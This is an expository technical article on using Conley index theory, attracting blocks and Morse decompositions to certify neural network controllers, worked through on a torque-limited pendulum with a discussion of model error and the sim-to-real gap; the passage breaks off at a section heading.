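# Conley Index and Morse Decomposition Methods for Certifying Neural Network Controllers

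## The problem: a learned policy, an imperfect model and a question about long-run behaviour

Conley index theory is a branch of dynamical systems, the mathematical study of how things that change over time behave in the long run. The American mathematician Charles Conley founded the theory and set it out in a 1978 monograph. A Morse decomposition, which belongs to the same theory, sorts everything a system can go on doing forever into a finite, ordered list of pieces, so that motion between pieces only runs down the list. Such descriptions are deliberately coarse, recording where the system can end up but not the exact path it takes.

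For decades, the main users of Conley index and Morse decomposition methods were mathematicians working on differential equations. *Morse Graphs* (Vieira, Granados and colleagues, 2022) applied the methods to robot controllers, including neural networks. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025) points out that training usually gives a neural network controller no guarantee of stability. The simulator that engineers use to check the controller is also always slightly wrong. These errors make its exact predictions wrong, but its coarse predictions may still be correct.

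### A pendulum with a weak motor

Most of the ideas fit on a pendulum: a rigid pole with a weight at one end and a motor at the pivot. The task is to bring the pole upright and hold it there. Vieira and colleagues simulate it with the equation

mℓ²θ̈ = mGℓ sin θ − βθ̇ + u

where θ is the angle from upright, m the mass, ℓ the length of the pole, G the acceleration due to gravity, β the friction and u the motor's torque. They keep u between −0.6372 and 0.6372. Gravity pulls hardest on a horizontal pole, with a torque of mGℓ, and this motor cannot match it. A pole that hangs straight down therefore has to swing back and forth to build up speed before it can get over the top.

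The ratio of the torque limit to mGℓ matters more than either number alone. *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard, 2025) uses this fact to transfer policies between pendulums of different sizes. The paper's physical pendulum has a mass of 1.07 kg, a length of 0.37 m and a torque limit of 1.6 newton-metres, so the ratio is about 0.41.

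A policy is the function that chooses the torque from the current state. Vieira and colleagues trained a neural network policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave it a reward of 1 whenever the pendulum was close to upright and at rest, and 0 otherwise. Every way of failing earns 0, so the training reward doesn't indicate which kind of failure the finished policy will produce. For comparison, they ran a linear-quadratic regulator, a textbook controller whose torque is a fixed multiple of the angle plus a fixed multiple of the speed, capped at the motor's limit.

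### From the equation to attractors

The state of the pendulum is the pair (θ, θ̇), its angle and angular velocity. Once the policy is fixed, the current state determines the state a moment later. The closed-loop map f takes each state to the state reached after a fixed time under the policy. For the pendulum that time is one second, so f(x) is the pendulum's state one second after it was in state x. Applying f repeatedly gives a trajectory x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on.

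A set S is invariant if the map f sends it onto itself, f(S) = S. The upright resting position is an invariant set if the policy can hold the pole there. The whole loop of states in a steady rocking motion is also an invariant set.

The linear controller also has unwanted invariant sets. When the pole leans far to one side, the controller pushes it towards upright at full torque. The pole can stand still if gravity and the motor cancel, which happens when mGℓ sin θ equals the torque limit. Two angles satisfy this, one above the horizontal and one below it. The upper equilibrium is unstable because if the pole sinks a little, gravity's torque grows and the pole sinks further. The lower one is stable because gravity's torque weakens as the pole sinks, so the motor pushes it back. The pole stays there with the motor at full torque and never reaches upright.

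The stuck position below the horizontal is an attractor, an invariant set to which all nearby trajectories converge. The balance point above the horizontal is a saddle, which trajectories approach along some directions and leave along others. Vieira and colleagues found three attractors for the linear controller, the upright position and one stuck position on each side, which fits the hand calculation. When they raised the upper torque bound from 0.637 through 0.724 to 0.736, one attractor and one saddle collided and disappeared. This happens because the two angles in the balance equation meet at the horizontal when the torque limit equals mGℓ, and a higher limit leaves no angle at which the forces cancel. That puts mGℓ at about 0.736 and the original pair of angles at about 60° and 120° from upright.

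A region of attraction is a set of starting states from which every trajectory converges to a given attractor. The largest such set is the attractor's basin. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) also require that trajectories stay inside the set as they converge. They study the same pendulum equation under a linear controller, but in their version a pole that tilts past a certain angle falls over and cannot recover. Better training may enlarge a region of attraction, but not always to the whole state space. For example, the two-wheeled balancing robot in *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) has motors too weak for any controller to succeed from every starting state.

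A Lipschitz constant of f lets us extend results about single trajectories to whole neighbourhoods. It is a number L such that one application of f leaves two states at most L times as far apart as they were: ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. If L is 3, two pendulums that start 0.01 apart are at most 0.03 apart a second later, so a simulation of one also shows roughly where the other will be. Such a constant exists under weak assumptions, and Richards and colleagues note that neural network policies satisfy them, but knowing that the constant exists does not give its value.

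### Three coarse questions

Before switching on the motor, it is useful for an engineer to know how many long-run outcomes exist, which starting states lead to each, and whether any outcome is a failure. The pole's exact angle nine seconds later is of little use.

Some of the answers can be worked out by hand for the linear controller, but not for the network. Plotting the network's torque at zero speed against gravity's torque would locate the resting positions, which are the angles where the two cancel. The plot would not reveal a pole that rocks back and forth forever, and no such plot can be drawn for a robot with a dozen joints.

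### Why simulated runs do not settle them

The obvious approach is to simulate. Vieira and colleagues did this to get a reference for scoring their method. They started the pendulum from about 3.1 million states, on a grid of 1,257 angles by 2,514 speeds, and ran each start for up to 500 steps of 0.01 seconds. The linear controller reached the goal from 38.63% of the starts and the neural network from 18.56%. They rightly put "ground truth" in quotation marks, since the simulations cover only a finite grid of starts and at most 500 steps from each.

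Even three million simulated states leave gaps between them. The grid points lie about 0.005 apart, so any state in between is within about 0.0035 of a simulated one. With L = 3, a value chosen only for illustration, the distance between the two trajectories could grow to 3⁵ × 0.0035, or about 0.85, after five seconds. That is roughly 50° of angle, enough to separate a pole that recovers from one that does not. The Lipschitz constant therefore lets us use a simulation to estimate nearby trajectories over a short run, but the estimate is nearly useless over a long one.

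Statistics can help with untested starting states. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, use a finite set of runs to bound the probability of failure at a confidence level the user chooses. In the simplest case, if 300 random starts all succeed, the chance of failure from another random start is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound is useful, but it applies to a random start rather than to any particular one. A controller that fails from a thousandth of the state space would still pass the same test about three times in four.

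The runs also have a time limit, so a pole that would have needed six seconds to reach the goal counts as a failure in the reference data. A pole that reaches the goal counts as a success without any check that it stays there. A finite run cannot show whether a pole is converging very slowly or not at all.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list the ways in which simulators differ from real machines, such as wrong values for mass and friction, joints that flex and parts that wear. They warn that a policy can do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. Their list also includes a problem that directly affects the pendulum. A motor's torque scales with its battery's voltage, so a drop in voltage immediately lowers the maximum torque, and simulators rarely model this. An engineer who analyses the linear controller with an upper torque bound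 of 0.736 would find no stuck position on that side, but a battery that delivers 13% less torque brings the stuck position back.

How badly simulation can mislead is clear from a 2024 competition in which teams trained policies to swing up a double pendulum. Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence*, report the results for the four finalists. The organisers scored each policy in simulation for performance and for robustness, which included runs with altered model parameters, and then gave it ten trials of ten seconds on the real machine. These are the figures for the acrobot, the version driven at the joint between the two links:

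| Policy | Simulated performance | Simulated robustness | Swing-ups on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1 of 10 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.63 | 0.73 | 8 of 10 |
| EvolSAC | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0 of 10 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.31 | 0.24 | 10 of 10 |

The policy with the worst simulated scores was the only one that never failed in the hardware trials. The comparison is not quite fair, because its team had retrained it on data from the real machine and those trials included random pushes. The contrast was milder with the motor at the other joint, and HistorySAC managed seven swing-ups. But a good robustness score, which is itself a summary of simulated runs, guaranteed little about performance on the real machine. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar result from an earlier cart-and-pole experiment, in which the policy swung the pole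 up consistently in simulation but failed on the hardware.

A better simulator would make such failures rarer, but even a very accurate one would not always show how many outcomes exist. Gameiro, Gelb and Mischaikow (2025) give a simple example in *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning*. Their function of one variable is 0 up to x = 1/2, then climbs with slope 2, then levels off at height h. Its fixed points, the values that it sends to themselves, lie where the graph meets the diagonal. If h is exactly 1, there are two fixed points, at 0 and 1. If h is slightly less than 1, there is only the one at 0, and if h is slightly more, there are three. A model fitted to data from the h = 1 function can therefore be accurate to any number of decimal places and still have the wrong number of fixed points. The same problem arises for the pendulum when its torque limit is close to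 mGℓ.

At best, one can bound the model error, which is the largest distance, over all states, between the true closed-loop map and the one under analysis. Even this bound has to be established. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a bound on the gap between simulator and real system that covers the whole state space but holds only with a stated probability.

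### Certificates, estimates and false positives

A certificate is a statement with a proof that it holds for every state it covers and every model error within a stated bound, whereas an estimate is a score on test data. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) gives an estimate when it runs simulations from 100 random starts and treats a small worst-case error as evidence that the system is "likely" to be stable over the region tested. The paper separately proves stability close to the target.

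A proof about a fitted model and simulation evidence about the original system are easy to confuse when one project contains both. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) fits a neural network to simulated pendulum data and constructs a controller together with a stability proof for the fitted network. The proof doesn't cover the original pendulum equations, for which the evidence is a set of successful simulations with the same controller.

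An estimate can be close to the proven result. For a pendulum, *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the region where a deliberate search found no counterexamples with the region that a verification program could prove safe. The two areas were almost identical for the initial controller, but only the proof shows that no counterexample exists.

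The most serious error is a false positive, a state wrongly declared to lie in a region of attraction. Leaving out a good state reduces the robot's working range, but including a bad one can lead someone to release the pole from a position where it will fall. In *Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees*, Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) fitted a model to 300 pendulum trajectories, and their first analysis of it produced false positives over 2% of the state space. Such figures depend on a reference region computed by simulation, so even a false-positive rate of zero is an estimate.

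Two established methods aim to certify the same kind of controller. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that falls at every step as the system moves towards the target. Richards and colleagues explain that the states below a suitable level therefore form a region of attraction. Reachability analysis, which *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) summarises, computes sets guaranteed to contain every state the robot can reach and checks that they stay within safe limits. Conley's theory instead builds on attracting blocks, which are regions that the closed-loop map sends strictly inside themselves.

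The evidence for that alternative varies in strength, and the theorems are the strongest part. Gameiro and colleagues prove that a sufficiently accurate neural network model is enough to recover a coarse description of the true system, but they do not quantify the accuracy required. Computations that directly query a simulator analyse actual trained policies, but their conclusions are only as reliable as the simulator and the numerical bounds. Models fitted to trajectory data need far fewer simulated steps but introduce a fitting error. For robots with too many dimensions to divide into a grid, *MORALS* (2023) carries out the analysis in a compressed representation learned by a network, and the information lost in compression is another source of error. Lyapunov and reachability methods are the standard of comparison, in some cases on this same pendulum.

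## Theorems on what survives a small model error

The one-variable example from Gameiro and colleagues, whose number of fixed points depends on the exact height at which its graph levels off, is simple enough to work out what a small model error leaves intact. Write f_θ for the function on the interval [−2, 2] that levels off at height θ, which has nothing to do with the pendulum's angle:

- f_θ(x) = 0 for x ≤ 1/2
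- f_θ(x) = 2x − 1 for 1/2 ≤ x ≤ (θ + 1)/2
- f_θ(x) = θ for x ≥ (θ + 1)/2

The fixed points are 0, 1 and θ if θ > 1, 0 and 1 if θ = 1, and only 0 if θ < 1. When the true value of θ is 1, we cannot determine the number of fixed points from a fitted model of any finite accuracy, because the fitted value can be above or below 1.

In two or more dimensions, it is not safe to assume that a real robot will never meet an exceptional parameter value like θ = 1. Gameiro and colleagues point to families of maps in which the bifurcation points, the parameter values where the dynamics change abruptly, form a set of positive measure. A parameter drawn at random from such a family has a nonzero probability of being a bifurcation point.

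Kalies, Mischaikow and Vandervorst (2026), in *A Homological Approach to Dynamics*, trace the difficulty to the definition of an invariant set, f(S) = S, which is an exact equation that no amount of data can confirm. They had concluded earlier, in *Lattice Structures for Attractors II* (2014), that the structure of invariant sets need not be computable, although a computer can in principle find neighbourhoods that trajectories enter on their way to an attractor. The difficulty can be avoided by replacing the equation with a condition that tolerates small errors.

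### Attracting blocks and their margins

An attracting block is a compact (closed and bounded) set N that the map f sends into its own interior, so f(N) ⊂ int N. Its margin is the distance from f(N) to the outside of N, which is positive because f(N) is compact and does not touch the boundary of N.

An attracting block remains one under any model error smaller than its margin. Let N be an attracting block with margin ε under f, and let g be any continuous map that differs from f by less than ε at every state in N. For every state x in N, f(x) is at least ε from the outside of N and g(x) is less than ε from f(x), so g(x) is in the interior of N. N is therefore an attracting block for g as well. The argument works in any number of dimensions, and errors at states outside N do not affect it.

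For θ = 1.5, Gameiro and colleagues use the blocks [−2, 0.25] and [1.25, 2]. The function f_1.5 sends all of [−2, 0.25] to 0 and all of [1.25, 2] to 1.5. Each of these values is 0.25 from the nearest end of its block, so both margins are 0.25. Any continuous map within 0.25 of f_1.5 therefore traps trajectories in the same two intervals.

Every trajectory that starts in an attracting block stays there and converges to an attractor inside it, so the block is a region of attraction. The attractor may be larger than one would like. For example, [−2, 2] is also an attracting block for f_1.5, with a margin of 0.5, but its attractor is the entire segment from 0 to 1.5. Even in a small block, a model error can change what the attractor looks like. Kalies and colleagues draw two functions that share an attracting block, but trajectories in the block settle at a fixed point under one function and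 oscillate under the other. For the pendulum, the block would guarantee that the pole stays near upright but would not rule out a permanent wobble.

In this example, 0.25 is also the largest error that the upper attractor can withstand. If we subtract 0.26 from f_1.5 everywhere, the only remaining fixed point is at −0.26. A trajectory from x = 2 then moves to 1.24, 1.22, 1.18 and so on, falling slowly at first, until it reaches −0.26.

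The margin also depends on the choice of block. Gameiro and colleagues mention [1.35, 2] as an alternative, but its margin is only 0.15. For θ up to 1.5, the best margin that any interval [a, 2] around the upper attractor can have is (θ − 1)/2, which is 0.01 at θ = 1.02. At θ = 1 no attracting block isolates the upper fixed point, because trajectories that start just below it move away. The shrinking margin therefore warns an engineer that the fixed-point count is becoming fragile as θ falls towards 1.

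### Disturbances that change at every step

A wrong mass in the simulator produces the same error every time the robot visits a given state. Gusts of wind do not. The proof above covers them anyway, because it looks at one step at a time. Suppose the real system follows

x_{k+1} = f(x_k) + e_k

where the disturbance e_k can be different at every step but is always smaller than ε. If x_k is in N, then f(x_k) is at least ε from the outside, so x_{k+1} is also in N, and the same holds at the next step. Yu and Wang (2026), in *From Flows to Maps*, use this argument to show that an attractor inside a block can absorb such disturbances forever. The trajectory need not converge any more. With disturbances of up to 0.2, the upper trajectory of f_1.5 can wander between 1.3 and 1.7 indefinitely, but it cannot leave [1.25, 2].

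Model error reduces the margin a block has left for disturbances. If a block has a margin of 0.25 under the model and the model error is at most 0.1, a margin of at least 0.15 remains under the true map for disturbances such as gusts. Yu and Wang prove a related result about the largest disturbance under which trajectories from a given starting set stay in a block. If the map changes by at most δ, this threshold also changes by at most δ.

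Older stability theorems hold for "sufficiently small" errors without specifying a size. In *Intensity* (2020), Meyer and McGehee set out to provide one for differential equations. Their intensity of attraction is the largest disturbance, whether changing or constant, that can act on a system indefinitely without driving it out of an attractor's basin. According to the survey *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021), they prove that if the error in the equation is smaller than the intensity, the attractors of the true and approximate systems both lie in a bounded region that trajectories cannot leave.

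### From an error in the equation to an error in the map

Engineers usually know the error in a differential equation better than the error in the closed-loop map. They may know that the motor's torque is accurate to 1%, for example, but not how far that can move the pole in one second. Let η be the largest difference between the velocities that the true equation and the model assign to the same state. Let L now be a Lipschitz constant of the equation's right-hand side, rather than of the map as before. After a time τ, the two closed-loop maps differ by at most

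η(e^{Lτ} − 1)/L

The formula comes from following the gap between a true trajectory and a modelled one that start at the same state. The model's error widens the gap at a rate of at most η. Once the trajectories separate, they pass through different states, where the velocities can differ by up to L times the gap, and this can widen it further. A gap that starts at zero and grows at rate η plus L times its own size reaches the value above at time τ. Yu and Wang prove this bound for time-varying disturbances, which include a fixed model error as a special case.

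An error in the policy enters in the same way. If a compressed copy of the policy network gives torques that are off by up to δ, the pendulum's angular acceleration is off by up to δ/(mℓ²). For the physical pendulum of Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard, which has a mass of 1.07 kg and a length of 0.37 m, an error of 0.016 N·m (1% of the torque limit) changes the acceleration by about 0.11 rad/s².

Measuring the pole's speed in units of √(G/ℓ), about 5.1 radians per second, gives a reasonable L. With no friction and a constant torque, L is then about 5.1 per second and η about 0.021 per second. Over a tenth of a second, the bound on the map error is 0.0028, or at most 0.16° of angle. Over one second, the step Vieira and colleagues used for their pendulum, the bound is 0.71, or about 40°. Few useful blocks around the upright position would have a margin that large.

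The bound does not account for the corrective effect of feedback. A good policy pushes the pole back towards its intended path, which should reduce the gap, but the Lipschitz constant L measures only how fast velocities change with the state, not whether that change reduces the gap. A policy that reacts sharply to small deviations can even increase L and make the bound worse. A more accurate model also helps little over long times. The lecture notes *Differential Equations of Mathematical Physics* (2015) point out that the trajectories of two nearby equations stay close only for logarithmic times. In the pendulum example, a model ten times as accurate would delay the bound from reaching a given size by less than half a second.

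Attracting blocks avoid this problem because the error does not have to accumulate from step to step. If the map error over one step of length τ is smaller than the margin, the true state is back inside the block at the end of the step, and the same argument applies to the next step. The exponential growth therefore matters only over a single step, however long the robot runs.

A very short τ might then seem ideal, but the margin shrinks along with it, since the system has less time to move inwards. Yu and Wang give an example in which both effects are easy to calculate. The state x moves at velocity x when x is below 1/2 and at velocity 1 − x when it is above, so it drifts towards an attractor at 1 from any positive start. The drift is fastest at x = 1/2, where its speed is 1/2, and a steady push to the left has to exceed 1/2 to drive the state past 0 and out of the basin. The largest margin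 of any block for the time-τ map is 1 − e^{−τ/2}, and L is 1. Dividing this margin by the growth factor e^τ − 1 gives the largest equation error that the method can certify:

| Time step τ | Largest margin | Map error for each unit of η | Largest η certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.105 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.393 | 1.718 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.865 | 53.6 | 0.016 |

The attractor withstands any error below 0.5. A time step of 0.1 certifies most of that range, while a step of 4 certifies almost none of it, even though its margin is much larger. Margins for different time steps are therefore comparable only after each is divided by its step. Longer steps are better for grid computations, however, because a state that barely moves in one step may not leave its grid cell.

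If the differential equation is known, one can use it directly instead of the map. Yu and Wang show that a region with a smooth boundary traps every trajectory under disturbances smaller than r if the inward component of the velocity exceeds r by some fixed amount at every boundary point. This test involves no exponential, but it requires the velocity at every boundary point, which a simulator that returns only the next state does not provide.

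A block for the time-τ map also does not constrain the motion between steps. The pole could leave the block and return within the same second, which would matter for the safety of anyone standing next to the robot. This does not affect where the pole ends up, since Yu and Wang prove that an attractor of the differential equation has the same basin under the time-τ map.

### Morse decompositions

A Morse decomposition covers the whole state space, whereas a single block concerns only one attractor. The decomposition is a finite, ordered collection of disjoint, compact invariant sets, called Morse sets. Under the definition used in *An Equivariant Approach to Topological Dynamics* (Rivas, Iwasaki and Vasudevan, 2026), every trajectory approaches one of these sets in the long run. If a trajectory can also be traced backwards forever and does not lie in a Morse set, it must come from a higher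 set and approach a lower one.

For f_1.5 the Morse sets can be the three fixed points 0, 1 and 1.5, with 1 above the other two. An orbit that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0, while one that starts at 1.1 goes to 1.2, 1.4 and then 1.5. No orbit goes from 0 to 1.5 or back, so neither is above the other. In the pendulum with the linear controller, each saddle is above both the upright position and the stuck position on the same side.

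A system generally has many Morse decompositions. One could also describe f_1.5 with two sets, the point 0 and the whole segment [1, 1.5], and ignore what happens inside the segment. Gameiro and colleagues treat choosing a decomposition as choosing a resolution. A system can have infinitely many attractors, in which case any finite list leaves out some detail.

These invariant sets can be described using attracting blocks, which one can check. Each Morse set is the largest invariant set in what remains of some block after smaller blocks are removed. For example, removing [−2, 0.25] and [1.25, 2] from the full interval [−2, 2] leaves the states between 0.25 and 1.25, and the only trajectory that stays among them for all past and future time is the fixed point at 1. The framework that separates the Morse sets survives a model error if the blocks do.

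Theorem 2.25 of Gameiro and colleagues applies to any continuous map f that sends a compact state space X into its own interior. For any Morse decomposition of f, there is an ε > 0 such that every continuous map g from X to itself within ε of f has a Morse decomposition that embeds in the one chosen for f. This means that each Morse set of g corresponds to a different Morse set of f, and the order of the sets of g is consistent with that of the corresponding sets of f. Corresponding sets also have the same Conley index, an algebraic label for the behaviour near an invariant set.

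The proof picks one attracting block for each attractor that the decomposition uses. There are finitely many blocks, so their margins have a minimum, which is ε. All the blocks remain attracting blocks for g, and the nonempty maximal invariant sets between them form the Morse decomposition of g.

Some Morse sets may become empty under a model error, which is how they vanish. For example, f_1 has Morse sets 0 and 1, with 1 above 0. The block [−2, 0.5] has a margin of 0.5 and the full interval has a margin of 1, so ε is 0.5. For θ = 0.9, no trajectory stays above 0.5 forever, so the upper Morse set is empty. For θ = 1.3, the upper Morse set is the whole segment from 1 to 1.3, which contains two fixed points. In both cases, a trajectory that enters [−2, 0.5] never leaves, and any other recurrent behaviour lies above 0.5. This holds for every θ between 0.5 and 1.5, including the troublesome value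 of 1.

Unlike saddles, the sets at the bottom of the order cannot vanish in this way, because each is an attractor with its own attracting block, and a non-empty attracting block always contains an attractor. If the model error is below ε, the real robot therefore also has, in some form, any failure mode at the bottom of the model's Morse decomposition. The linear controller's stuck position disappeared at a higher torque limit only because the change was too large for its block to remain attracting.

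The ε in the theorem need not be small. Kalies and colleagues divide the interval [−2, 2] into five pieces and consider a function with an attractor near each end and an unstable fixed point in the middle. Their coarse description also holds for a second function that differs from the first by an amount comparable to the interval's length. The second function may produce far more complicated motion near the middle, but trajectories that leave the middle still end up near one end or the other.

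A description that tolerates model error gives less detail. For a model of a fish population, Kalies and colleagues computed one description that is valid for every combination of two parameters between 23.15 and 23.45. It has a single set at the bottom of the order. When they fixed both parameters at 23.15 and used equally fine cells, they found two such sets, so the population has two possible long-run outcomes depending on where it starts. The broader description is correct for this case but does not separate the two outcomes.

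### Recovering the true system from a fitted network

Theorem 2.25 assumes that the map f is known and describes maps near it. In practice, an engineer has only a model of the true map. Theorem 1.4 of Gameiro and colleagues covers this case. The state space is a finite union of polytopes, and the true map f is again continuous and sends the state space into its own interior. The model G is a neural network with piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU. If G is within a sufficiently small distance ρ of f, the theorem guarantees that one can recover any chosen Morse decomposition of f from G, along with the Conley index of each Morse set.

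The network in this theorem models the closed-loop map f, which combines the policy with the robot's body and motors. The policy need not be a neural network. If it is, there are two networks, and the theorem concerns the accuracy of the one that models f. The policy network can have any size or design that keeps f continuous.

The proof uses the fact that piecewise-linear networks divide the state space into polytopes and are affine on each one, which makes it easy to bound where each polytope goes. Gameiro and colleagues cut the polytopes into small cells and draw an arrow from each cell to every cell it might reach, allowing for the error ρ. Groups of cells that lie on loops of arrows become the nodes of the Morse graph. An order-preserving map then assigns these nodes to the Morse sets of f, with at least one node for every Morse set.

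Several nodes may share a Morse set, which allows the method to handle f_1. If the network equals f_θ with θ slightly below 1, it has no fixed point near 1, but it maps the cell around 1 so close to itself that the graph contains an arrow from that cell to itself. This gives the second node. If θ is slightly above 1, the graph may merge the fixed points at 1 and θ into one node. If it separates them, Gameiro and colleagues assign both nodes to the Morse set at 1. The method can thus recover the true function's two fixed points from a network that has one or three.

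The theorem establishes that an assignment of nodes to Morse sets exists, but nobody can write it down for a real robot because the true Morse decomposition is unknown. The theorem also does not give a value for ρ.

If the function is known, the proof gives an explicit bound on the error and the cell size. Both must be less than a quarter of every margin, and small enough that widening a block by that amount moves its image by at most a quarter of its margin. For f_1.5, whose two blocks have margins of 0.25, an error and cell size below 1/32 (about 0.031), an eighth of the margin, are enough to recover the three Morse sets and their order.

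No single value of ρ works for every function, so the required accuracy must depend on the function being learned. For any ρ, let the true function be f_θ with θ = 1 + ρ/2. A small ReLU network can reproduce f_1 exactly, and it meets the requirement because its distance from f_θ is ρ/2. But f_θ has an attractor at θ, separate from the fixed point at 1, and the two cannot be distinguished in f_1.

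Gameiro and colleagues concede that a theorem without a bound on ρ "may appear to be a weak result". They explain that how accurate the model has to be depends on the shapes of attractors and their basin boundaries, which can be extremely complicated. Because they assume only that f is continuous, they see no way to get a sharp value from finite data. They suggest that stronger assumptions, such as a known Lipschitz constant for f, might help, but leave that to future work.

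This gap matters less for certification, because engineers do not need to know ρ in advance. They can find an attracting block for the fitted model, compute its margin and check whether the model error is smaller than the margin. Rivas and colleagues use a theorem of Bailon and colleagues that allows this comparison even when the model works on a compressed version of the state. The difficult part is bounding the error at every state the block covers. In their examples, Rivas and colleagues estimated the margin and took the largest error over a sample of states, so those results are estimates rather than certificates.

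## What the Conley index adds

A node of a Morse graph marks a region where recurrence is possible. The graph alone does not show whether anything recurs there, because coarse cells and the allowance for model error can both produce loops of arrows that no trajectory follows. An attracting block always contains an attractor, so only nodes higher in the order, such as saddles, are in doubt. The Conley index can often resolve this doubt. It is the algebraic label that stays the same under small model errors, by Theorem 2.25 of Gameiro and colleagues, and one can compute it from attracting blocks without knowing the invariant set.

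### Homology and the index map

Homology counts the features of a shape by dimension. Dimension 0 counts connected pieces, dimension 1 counts circles or holes, and dimension 2 counts cavities (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Topological Data Analysis and Topological Deep Learning Beyond Persistent Homology*). A disc has one piece and no holes, while a ring has one piece and one hole. Stretching or bending the shape does not change these counts.

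The features of each dimension k span a vector space H_k. A continuous map from a shape to itself sends pieces to pieces and loops to loops, so it gives a matrix on each H_k. For a ring, the matrix on H_1 is [1] if the map wraps the ring once around itself, [−1] if it wraps the ring once in the opposite direction, and [0] if it squeezes the ring into a short arc.

The index applies this idea to the region around an invariant set. Gameiro and colleagues build it in four steps:

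- An isolating neighbourhood is a region whose largest invariant set stays away from the region's boundary.
- An index pair (P₁, P₀) consists of two compact sets, with P₀ inside P₁, such that P₁ without P₀ is an isolating neighbourhood of the set S under study. P₀ works as the exit.
- The index map collapses P₀ to a single point. It agrees with f as long as x and f(x) both lie in P₁ outside P₀, and it sends everything else to the collapsed point. The pair qualifies only if this map is continuous, which holds for any two nested attracting blocks.
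- The homology Conley index of S is the set of matrices that the index map gives on homology, up to shift equivalence. The collapsed point does not count as a piece.

Shift equivalence is necessary because two index pairs for the same set can give matrices of different sizes. In the definition that Mischaikow and Weibel (2023) use in *Computing the Conley Index*, matrices α and β are shift equivalent if there are matrices r and s and a positive whole number m with

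rα = βr, sβ = αs, sr = αᵐ and rs = βᵐ

With rational coefficients, this amounts to discarding the part of each matrix with eigenvalue 0 and comparing the rest up to a change of basis. Features that disappear after a few steps therefore do not affect the index. The index is trivial if some power of the matrix is zero, because the whole matrix is then discarded.

### The two blocks and the gap between them

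The function f_1.5 has the attracting blocks [−2, 0.25] and [1.25, 2]. For each block, P₁ is the block itself and P₀ is empty. Each block is an interval, so it is a single piece with no holes, and f_1.5 maps it into itself. Its index is therefore [1] in dimension 0 and zero in every other dimension.

For the gap, P₁ is the full interval [−2, 2] and P₀ is the union of the two blocks. Collapsing both blocks to the same point joins the ends of the gap to form a circle. As x moves along the gap from 0.25 to 1.25, its image starts in the lower block, which is the collapsed point, and stays there until x reaches 0.625. As x goes from 0.625 to 1.125, the image goes from 0.25 to 1.25, once around the circle in the same direction. After that, the image lies in the upper block, which is also the collapsed point. The index is therefore [1] in dimension 1 and zero in all other dimensions.

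The dimension in which the index appears has a simple meaning for equilibria. According to *Conley's index and connection matrices for non-experts* (2019), a hyperbolic equilibrium with n unstable directions has its index in dimension n. It is convenient to record the features as a polynomial, with 1 for dimension 0, t for dimension 1 and t² for dimension 2. These are the indices for a system with two state variables that moves continuously in time, like the pendulum:

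| Invariant set | Index |
|---|---|
| Attracting equilibrium | 1 |
| Saddle | t |
| Repelling equilibrium | t² |
| Attracting back-and-forth motion | 1 + t |
| An attractor and a saddle that can collide and vanish, taken together | 0 |

The back-and-forth motion has a ring-shaped attracting block, which is why its index, 1 + t, has the extra t. A ring that contains one attracting equilibrium and one saddle has the same index, so an index of 1 + t does not by itself prove that the system oscillates.

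### What trivial and non-trivial indices prove

A non-trivial index proves that the invariant set is not empty. If the region between P₀ and P₁ contained no invariant set, every trajectory would leave it, and because the region's closure is compact, all of them would leave within some fixed number n of steps. Applying the index map n times would then send everything to the collapsed point, so the nth power of its matrix would be zero and the index would be trivial.

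A trivial index does not imply that the invariant set is empty, as Gameiro and colleagues show with a coarser description of f_1.5. If P₀ is only the lower block [−2, 0.25], the rest of the interval contains the whole invariant segment from 1 to 1.5. Collapsing one end of an interval does not create a loop, so the index is trivial. The contributions of the attractor at 1.5 and the unstable fixed point at 1 cancel.

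When indices cancel like this, the invariant set is often fragile. The fixed point of f_1 at 1 also has a trivial index, and an arbitrarily small change to the function can remove it. For the pendulum with the linear controller, the stuck position and the nearby saddle have a trivial combined index, which is consistent with their disappearance when Vieira and colleagues raised the torque limit. If the combined index were non-trivial, some invariant set would have remained in the region as long as the region was still an isolating neighborhood.

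Gameiro and colleagues use the same rule to flag nodes that may be artefacts. If an outer approximation of the true map shows recurrence that the map does not have, the index there is always trivial. A trivial index therefore means that the node may be empty, and an engineer can try smaller cells or a better model in that region.

### Two attractors force something between them

The unstable fixed point of f_1.5 between its two attractors is an example of a general result. If f sends a connected, ball-like state space X into its own interior, and X contains two disjoint, connected attracting blocks N₁ and N₂, then there must also be an invariant set outside both blocks. To see why, we draw a path from N₁ to N₂ and collapse both blocks to one point, which turns the path into a loop. Trajectories cannot leave either block, so f sends the path to another path from N₁ to N₂. In a ball-like space,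 we can slide one path onto the other, so f sends the loop to itself. The matrix in dimension 1 is therefore [1], which makes the index non-trivial and guarantees the invariant set.

We can prove without homology that some points lie outside the basins of both attractors, because the basins are open and disjoint and so cannot fill a connected space. The Conley index also shows that the set left over has the same index in dimension 1 as a saddle, and that such a set exists for every model error smaller than the margins of X and the two blocks.

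A robot policy with a success attractor and a failure attractor therefore also has states from which it reaches neither. Such states may be rare, but for any fixed time limit, a simulated run that starts close enough to one of them will not reach either attractor in time.

### Why no continuous policy can always bring the pole upright

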